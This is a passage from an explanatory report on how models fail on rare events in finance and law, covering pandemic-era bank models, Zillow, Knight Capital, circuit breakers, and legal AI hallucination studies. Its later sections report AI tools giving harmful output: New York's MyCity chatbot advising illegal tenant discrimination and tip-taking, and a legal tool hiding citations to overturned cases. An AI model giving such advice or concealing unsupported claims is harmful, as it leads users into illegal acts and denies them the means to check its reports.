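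Changes of this kind are hard to test for because they affect every customer at once. A US bank with records of 10 million loans from 2010 to 2019 has plenty of evidence about individual borrowers but none about recessions, because the country had none in those years. For testing how a model handles a recession, those records amount to roughly ten observations, one for each year. If a severe recession has a 10% chance of starting in any given year, a decade of data has about a 35% chance of containing none.

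### Bank models in the pandemic

The Bank of England surveyed 32 UK banks in August 2020, and more than a third said Covid had hurt the performance of their machine learning models, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. Finextra puts the share at around 35%, or about 11 banks. These figures count banks that noticed a problem, so they don't show how large the errors were. The Bank concluded in *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* that models needed more continuous monitoring and validation than static tests provide.

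US unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020. In earlier downturns, that would have led to a wave of defaults, but government payments kept many households solvent, and lenders let millions of borrowers pause their payments. Under the CARES Act, passed that March, lenders generally had to keep reporting these borrowers as up to date if they had been up to date before the pause. The average FICO score, the most widely used US credit score, rose from 703 in 2019 to 710 in 2020. A clean payment record could now belong to someone who had stopped paying with the lender's permission, so the same inputs to a credit model no longer implied the same risk.

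Predicted losses were often too high as a result. JPMorgan Chase set aside $10.5 billion for credit losses in the second quarter of 2020, then released $5.2 billion of its reserves in the first quarter of 2021. Both models and managers' judgment went into these figures. Overestimating risk also harms people, because lenders turn away borrowers who would have repaid.

Fraud detection software looks for purchases that are unusual for a customer, and the COVID-19 lockdowns made almost everyone's purchases unusual. MIT Technology Review reported in May 2020 that the change in behaviour had disrupted models for fraud detection, stock control and marketing, and that some needed manual correction.

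The Federal Reserve Bank of New York suspended its model's weekly estimates of current economic growth in September 2021 because the pandemic had made the data too volatile. It resumed them two years later with a redesigned model. This was abstention applied to a whole model. The New York Fed could do this easily because no mortgage decisions depended on the estimates. A lender that switched off its credit model would have to have staff review every application or stop lending.

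### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018. Its software forecast what a house would sell for a few months later. The company used the forecast to make the owner an offer, then did light repairs and resold the house. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. That November it announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff, and it wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million. The home-buying business lost $881 million that year.

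Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. The company had made nearly 6% on each house in the second quarter, when prices rose faster than its model predicted. A slowdown in price growth, without a crash, was enough for it to expect a loss of 5% to 7% on each house in the fourth quarter.

Other accounts put more of the blame on managers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow had deliberately raised its offers to buy more houses and catch up with competitors. Its largest rival, Opendoor, bought even more houses that quarter and stayed in business, which suggests that the market alone didn't cause Zillow's failure. But Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when rising interest rates hit the housing market, so it may have been lucky in 2021 rather than better at forecasting.

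An accurate pricing model can also lose money because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of a company's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, three quarters of the houses the company buys will be overpriced, and it will overpay by 2.5% on average. A test on all houses would show no bias, because the bias appears only among the houses whose owners accept.

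The narrowness of the model's task did little to limit how much money Zillow had riding on it. If houses cost $350,000 each, a 5% error costs $17.5 million on 1,000 houses and $175 million on 10,000. A firm limit on how many unsold houses Zillow could hold would have reduced the loss, whichever explanation is right.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading has the clearest examples of such limits and of what happens without them. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US stockbrokers, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its software was an ordinary program, not a learned model. It followed rules written by programmers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges.

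The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the causes in a 2013 order:

1. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the part of the program that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function.
2. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
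3. When the market opened on August 1, customers' orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer tell that it had filled them.
4. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made those servers start Power Peg too.

The system made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but no software enforced it. The firm ended up with billions of dollars in unintended long and short positions.

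### Limits, kill switches and circuit breakers

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange. A broker's controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

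The US rule doesn't mention kill switches, which cancel a firm's open orders and stop it from sending new ones. The industry's own regulator, FINRA, recommended them in 2015, and major exchanges offer them. European Union rules require trading firms to have them.

A cap on total exposure would have stopped Knight's orders whether they came from old code, a typing error or a language model. Knight lost an average of $10 million a minute, and at that rate a person taking ten minutes to diagnose the fault would have cost the firm about $100 million. The cap has to be outside the program it limits, and someone has to set it low enough to stop a runaway system but high enough to allow legitimate trades on a busy day.

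Exchanges also have limits for the whole market. US stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless the fall comes late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. These circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020. The halts gave people time to reconsider, but no one can know how far prices would have fallen without them.

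Badly chosen limits can make a crisis worse. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The two limits were so close that investors had reason to sell quickly before the market shut. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. In the United States, a separate system for individual securities triggered nearly 1,300 halts on August 24, 2015. Many of the halts were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price these funds while trading in the shares kept stopping.

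### Bank assistants with approved answers

Customer assistants also receive odd requests. Bank of America's Erica, launched in 2018, matches each message to one of several hundred supported purposes and gives a prepared response, so it can't invent an overdraft rule. By the bank's own measure, more than 98% of customers find what they need, though customers who give up and phone a branch may be hard to count.

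In a 2023 report on chatbots in consumer finance, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) examined what happens to customers when these tools fail them. It estimated that 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and found that all ten of the largest banks had one. Customers, some of whom were trying to dispute a charge, complained that they kept getting the same unhelpful replies and couldn't reach a person. Banks have legal duties when a customer reports an error, and the CFPB warned that a bank may break the law if its chatbot doesn't recognise such a report.

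Complaints can't show how often this happens, since satisfied customers don't file them. They do show that a chatbot that can't invent a policy can still leave someone stuck when their problem isn't on its list, and that the customer bears the consequences unless the bank provides an easy way to leave the chatbot.

### General chatbots and agents on money questions

The British consumer group Which? published a test of six general AI tools in November 2025. It asked them 40 questions about money, law, travel and other consumer matters, and experts rated the answers for qualities such as accuracy, clarity and usefulness. Perplexity scored highest at 71%, ChatGPT scored 64% and Meta AI came last at 55%. The scores measure overall quality, so 64% doesn't mean that 36% of answers were wrong.

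One question, about how to invest an annual ISA allowance, deliberately gave the allowance as £25,000, although the limit on what people could pay into these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure, which could lead someone to break the tax rules. A scoped savings assistant could prevent this with one line of ordinary code that compares the amount with the current limit. The test is small and a year old, and newer models would probably do better, but false assumptions in customers' questions are a common reason routine requests go wrong.

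Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark, introduced in 2025, is a harder test based on professional work. Agents answer 537 expert-written questions by searching the web and company filings. OpenAI's o3 scored highest in the first results, at 46.8%. Anthropic reported about 61% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and several newer models have come out since. The leading models are still general-purpose, as GPT-4 was when it overtook BloombergGPT.

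Even if accuracy were much higher, at 95% per figure, a report with 20 figures would contain at least one error 64% of the time, assuming errors are independent. An analyst would still need to check the figures against the filings.

### Model risk management

Banks have a routine for controlling their models, which they call model risk management. US regulators set it out in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. That guidance is no longer in force. On April 17, 2026, the central bank and two other agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the main steps:

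1. Developers begin with a clear statement of the model's purpose, which guides their choice of data, methods and tests.
2. They test the model, for example on data from outside the original sample and from other periods.
3. Experts who are independent of the developers, and have enough standing to force changes, look for its errors and limits. This validation normally comes before the model's first use.
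4. The bank compares the model's outputs with real outcomes, and monitors whether changes in its customers, products or markets have made the model less accurate.
5. Before using the model for anything else, the bank considers further analysis and reviews its controls.

The statement of purpose serves much the same function as an operational design domain. For rare events in finance, the test on other periods matters most. If a bank randomly splits its loans from 2010 to 2019 into two halves, both come from the same calm decade, so a model can pass without being tested on a recession. In the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), supervisors warned banks that standard splits may miss such problems when the whole sample is unrepresentative.

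Monitoring outcomes is slow in lending. Suppose a credit model starts approving bad loans on January 1, the first payments are due a month later, and the bank counts a loan as in default when it is 90 days overdue. However often the bank checks, the first defaults won't appear until early May. By then, a bank that makes 2,000 loans a month will have made about 8,000.

Banks therefore also watch the inputs. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band when the bank built the model (b) with the share now (a), and adds up the results for all the bands:

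PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

If the low, middle and high bands held 20%, 50% and 30% of applicants and now hold 35%, 45% and 20%, the index is 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 indicates a minor change and one above 0.25 a major change. The index would have given poor warning in 2020 because it can detect a change in the mix of applicants, but not a change in how likely people with the same score are to repay.

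The Bank of England's supervisors told banks that checking a model every six months may be too infrequent if the model keeps adjusting itself. They also warned that AI models may deteriorate so abruptly that there is little time to repair them. They suggested preparing approved fallback models and, in extreme cases, kill switches. A simple older model is a sensible fallback, unless the economic change that broke the AI model has broken it too.

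### General-purpose models under the 2026 rules

The new US guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it, which probably includes the order router that ruined Knight. The agencies still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for both kinds of software. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

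The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners in November 2026. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order from that autumn. OCC (2026) advises examiners to give more weight to the consequences of a failure than to the sophistication of the technology. Its example is a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

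Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may document what a system should and shouldn't do, which data it can access, which actions it can take and when a person must step in. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Almost all of this is optional, because the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for AI in September.

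Britain instead applied its existing principles to every kind of model. The principles, SS1/23, have been in force since May 2024, and Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, describes them as having "enforcement bite". They are difficult to apply to language models. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several firms said they could no longer validate models by tracing how inputs lead to outputs. Some suggested relying more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. The pandemic is a reason to emphasise the limits, since tests and monitoring both depend on conditions that have already occurred.

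The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British firms treat customers, published examples of good and poor AI practice in October 2026. In November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to take enforcement action after it detected failings at more than 200 companies.

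Financial firms have so far given their AI agents little autonomy. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that 86% of firms use AI, citing a Bank of England and FCA survey published in October 2026. A Chinese summary of the results, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), reports that 80% have deployed agents but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expect agents to execute trades within a year. Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and their answers were self-reported.

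The same survey found that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, but only 24% of firms say they understand these systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the suppliers' assurances. No single bank can fix this weakness, because a faulty update to a shared model could cause the same mistake on the same day at every bank that uses it, even if each had validated its own product. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, says that the Bank of England is working on simulations to learn when AI trading agents might all act alike and make a market crisis worse.

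## Evidence from law

Legal questions have an unusually long tail because the right answer depends on the place, the date and the facts. Suppose there are 1,000 common legal questions. Across 50 states they become 50,000, and if a lawyer may need the law as it stood in any of the past ten years, they become 500,000. Unusual facts multiply the number again. Most of these combinations appear in few documents, and some have no settled answer because no court has decided them.

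A single court decision can also reverse the answer to a legal question. From 2002, the *Arturo D.* ruling let police in California search a car without a warrant if the driver couldn't produce identification. The state's supreme court overturned it in 2019, in *People v. Lopez*. Seventeen years of opinions and articles still describe the old rule as the law, so a model's training data may contain far more text supporting the wrong answer than the right one. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describe a similar problem in which a model trained on many statements of a general rule may apply it even when the document it is given contains the exception.

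### The first test of restricted research tools

Legal publishers try to solve this problem with retrieval-augmented generation. Software first searches an approved collection, such as a publisher's database of court decisions, for documents that seem relevant to the question. It then gives these documents to a language model, which writes an answer and cites them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its tool, and competitors made similar claims.

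Magesh and colleagues tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered publicly before starting:

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Questions from bar exam courses |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one group of states must help a disabled employee who has trouble commuting |
| Simple facts | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case |
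| False premise | 22 | A question assuming that blocking sunlight from someone's solar panels is theft |

The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support it. This is much broader than inventing a case. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers:

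| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4, which the researchers tested for comparison, hallucinated more often than any of these tools. But it had no search tool, and it was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it less likely to express uncertainty.

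An AI system that often declines to answer can still be unreliable when it does answer. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, so it often couldn't answer a question, but almost half of its complete answers were still wrong or cited the wrong source.

The first version of the study didn't include Westlaw's main research tool, because Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had refused three requests for access. The company objected to the results and then provided access, and the researchers published a revised comparison in June 2024. The main tool gave more accurate answers than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated nearly twice as often. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers contain more statements that could be wrong.

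Hallucination rates were high on general research questions and slightly higher on questions about a particular place or time. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the user's mistake, while Ask Practical Law AI usually refused to answer. The scoring contributed to this accuracy, because a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources counted as correct on these questions but not on others.

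The researchers chose difficult questions and don't claim that their rates apply to everything lawyers ask. With 202 questions, the margin of error on a rate of 17% is about five points. A journal published the study in 2025. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still cites its rates for retrieval systems in general, although the study covered three products from spring 2024.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

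Retrieval is most effective at preventing citations to invented legal authorities. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case described in Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, lawyers in New York used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline. Their brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

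A tool that can cite only documents in its collection can't cite *Varghese*, because the case doesn't exist. Ordinary software can enforce this restriction, and it can also check the citations in a finished brief. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records. But gaps in a narrow tool's collection can lead people to use a general-purpose one. The lawyers in *Mata* said they had turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases.

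A link to a real case doesn't guarantee that the case supports the answer. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It cited a real and rather obscure decision by a different judge. They found three other kinds of error that an approved collection doesn't prevent:

| Error | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread authority | Westlaw's tool said the Supreme Court had held that a lender who receives a loan's collateral has got back part of the money. The court had held the opposite. | Reading the case |
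| Outdated authority | Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. | A citator, which tracks whether later courts have overturned a case |
| Inapplicable authority | Asked about a deadline in bankruptcy cases, Lexis+ AI described a tax court deadline and cited a tax case. | Checking which court and statute the case concerns |

Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, so better search would probably help Lexis+ AI more. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but misunderstood them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers.

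A safeguard can also hide an error. Westlaw's AI tool sometimes stated a rule from an overturned case without a citation, so the reader had no link to check. Westlaw marks overturned cases with a red flag, and the researchers suspect that the tool removed citations to flagged cases after writing the answer. Removing the unsupported statement as well would be safer.

A lookup can expose an invented case in seconds, but to find a misread one, someone has to read and understand the decision. Magesh and colleagues argue that lawyers who check every statement this way may lose much of the time the tool saved them.

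### Legal products, ChatGPT and lawyers

Later tools did better on a different test. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Large US law firms supplied the 199 questions in the final results. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, source quality for 40% and presentation for 10%.

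The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT. Graders gave partial credit, so 80% doesn't mean that a fifth of the answers were wrong. The legal products did better on sources, averaging six points more than ChatGPT. Their specialised collections seem to have made answers easier to verify without making them more accurate.

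ChatGPT had better sources than the legal products on one type of question, the type that requires the latest information. It searches the web by default, while legal products often search only their own databases. One question was how many states required hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. Three states had such laws in March 2025, but Colorado's repeal took effect on July 1, and the test took place that month. ChatGPT identified the two remaining states, although it cited an article instead of the laws. None of the legal products mentioned Colorado.

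Unusual wording also caused problems for the AI products. One question was about what happens under California law if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised these as terms from the securities business and got full marks. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some treated it as a real estate question.

Scores were 14 points lower on average for the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Only ChatGPT did as well on these as on single-jurisdiction questions, but 14 questions are too few to be sure of this. Each question also specified where to look, for example in California's statutes and regulations, which removed part of the difficulty of real research.

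The averages may also undervalue the lawyers. They lost marks for short answers that left out details, but they had fewer scores of zero than the AI products. Someone who cares most about avoiding a completely wrong answer might therefore prefer the lawyers despite their lower average.

Companies could decline to take part in the Vals AI benchmark or withdraw before publication. LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the publisher vLex withdrew and that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, so the results don't show whether the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

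Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, which covers general models, ranked Claude Fable 5 first in October 2026 with 88.6% on a collection of legal reasoning tasks, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Most of these tasks give the model the text it has to analyse, so they don't test whether it can find the right legal authority.

A test of 23 models in November was closer to what the public needs. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that the models explained the law better than they directed people to local services, where they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria. One would expect this gap if models do worse on rarely documented facts, since many documents explain eviction but few give the opening hours of one county's legal aid office.

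Outdated cases are also still a problem. Hicks describes new research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that relied on decisions courts had set aside. The models also sometimes dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or conceded points their client didn't need to concede.

### A trial with law students

Lawyers normally edit what an AI tool produces, so the tool's own error rate doesn't determine how many mistakes reach a client. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested people and tools together in a randomised trial with 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Each student completed six tasks, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with Vincent AI (vLex's retrieval-based legal tool) and two with o1-preview (a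 general reasoning model from OpenAI).

LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that Vincent AI and o1-preview both substantially improved the quality of the work on four of the six tasks and saved time on nearly all of them. Statistically significant productivity gains ranged from 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and from 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

The tools differed more in how much invented material ended up in the students' work. Students who used o1-preview produced more of it than those who used Vincent AI. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) says that its tool hallucinated less than students working alone, but Schwarcz and colleagues describe the two amounts as roughly the same. Either way, the retrieval tool gave students most of the benefits of AI without an obvious increase in invented material.

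This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the two tools also used different models and interfaces. The researchers also didn't design the tasks around rare points of law. Practising lawyers might catch more errors than students, or fewer if they have less time.

Schwarcz and three colleagues ran another trial in 2026 with about 100 students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that newer tools produced better work than earlier ones and that using AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%. Students who used AI in the early stages understood the legal principles no worse later. This is somewhat reassuring about the loss of skills, but a short experiment can't show the effects of relying on AI for years.

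### Invented citations in court

Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025 because he found little data on how often AI-invented material reached courts. The database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and some in which AI use was only alleged. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

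Most of the cases involve people who represented themselves, though more than 800 involve lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found that of the 1,492 American cases in the database in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by early October.

Courts usually don't establish which tool the lawyers used:

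| Tool recorded | US cases involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| None named | 466 |
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | About 57 |
| Products sold to lawyers | 30 to 40 |
| Claude | 14 |
| Copilot | 6 |
| Gemini | 5 |
| Perplexity | 3 |

In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The appeals court warned that even tools from trusted legal companies carry a risk of errors.

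The database can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. For the same reason, it can't show which tools are safer. If lawyers had used ChatGPT for 100,000 filings and legal products for a million, the 57 known cases for ChatGPT and 35 for legal products would make ChatGPT's rate about 16 times as high. If the numbers of filings were reversed, the legal products' rate would be about six times as high.

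The rate of AI-invented citations has also been difficult to measure directly. Sobel, Liu and Park searched millions of American filings from 2015 to 2025 for invalid citations and found no spike after chatbots appeared. Their abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), reports that about 6% of citations were defective throughout, even before generative AI was common. Human mistakes on this scale could easily make invented cases hard to detect. If a million filings contain ten citations each, 600,000 citations will be defective without any AI. Adding five invented cases to each of a thousand filings would increase that number by less than 1%.

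The number of new cases in Charlotin's database fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases overall. The decline is plausible but may be smaller than it looks. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, but its fourth-quarter total was only 117, so some of the additions were probably older decisions. Even if lawyers are citing fewer invented cases, they may be misreading real ones as often as before, and judges are less likely to notice those errors.

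### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 for a narrow purpose, to help business owners understand the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI software and answered from official city information.

In 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found that New York City's chatbot was telling people to break the law. According to Vice's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*, it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and told business owners that they could take some of their workers' tips. Both topics were within the chatbot's scope.

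The advice on vouchers may be an example of the long tail. Landlords may legally refuse these vouchers in many parts of the United States, but not in New York City. A general model was probably trained on many statements that are correct elsewhere, and it may repeat them if the search fails to find the local rule or the model doesn't use it. This doesn't explain the advice on tips, since federal law also forbids employers to keep them.

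New York City left its business chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, on the Air Canada chatbot's mistake about bereavement fares: "That can't happen to government." Mayor Eric Adams defended the project and said improvements would make it the best chatbot of its kind, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business chatbot*.

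The British government reports 90% accuracy for GOV.UK Chat, which has a similar design, so the design alone doesn't determine how well such a tool works. New York could have listed the main legal duties of local businesses, written several questions about each and had city lawyers check the answers before launch. Such a test would have missed rare problems, but it would probably have caught the advice on tips.

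Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would close the chatbot, calling it "functionally unusable". He put its cost at about half a million dollars, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations alone cost nearly $600,000. The city had not set a date for taking it down at the time, but Vice later described it as discontinued.
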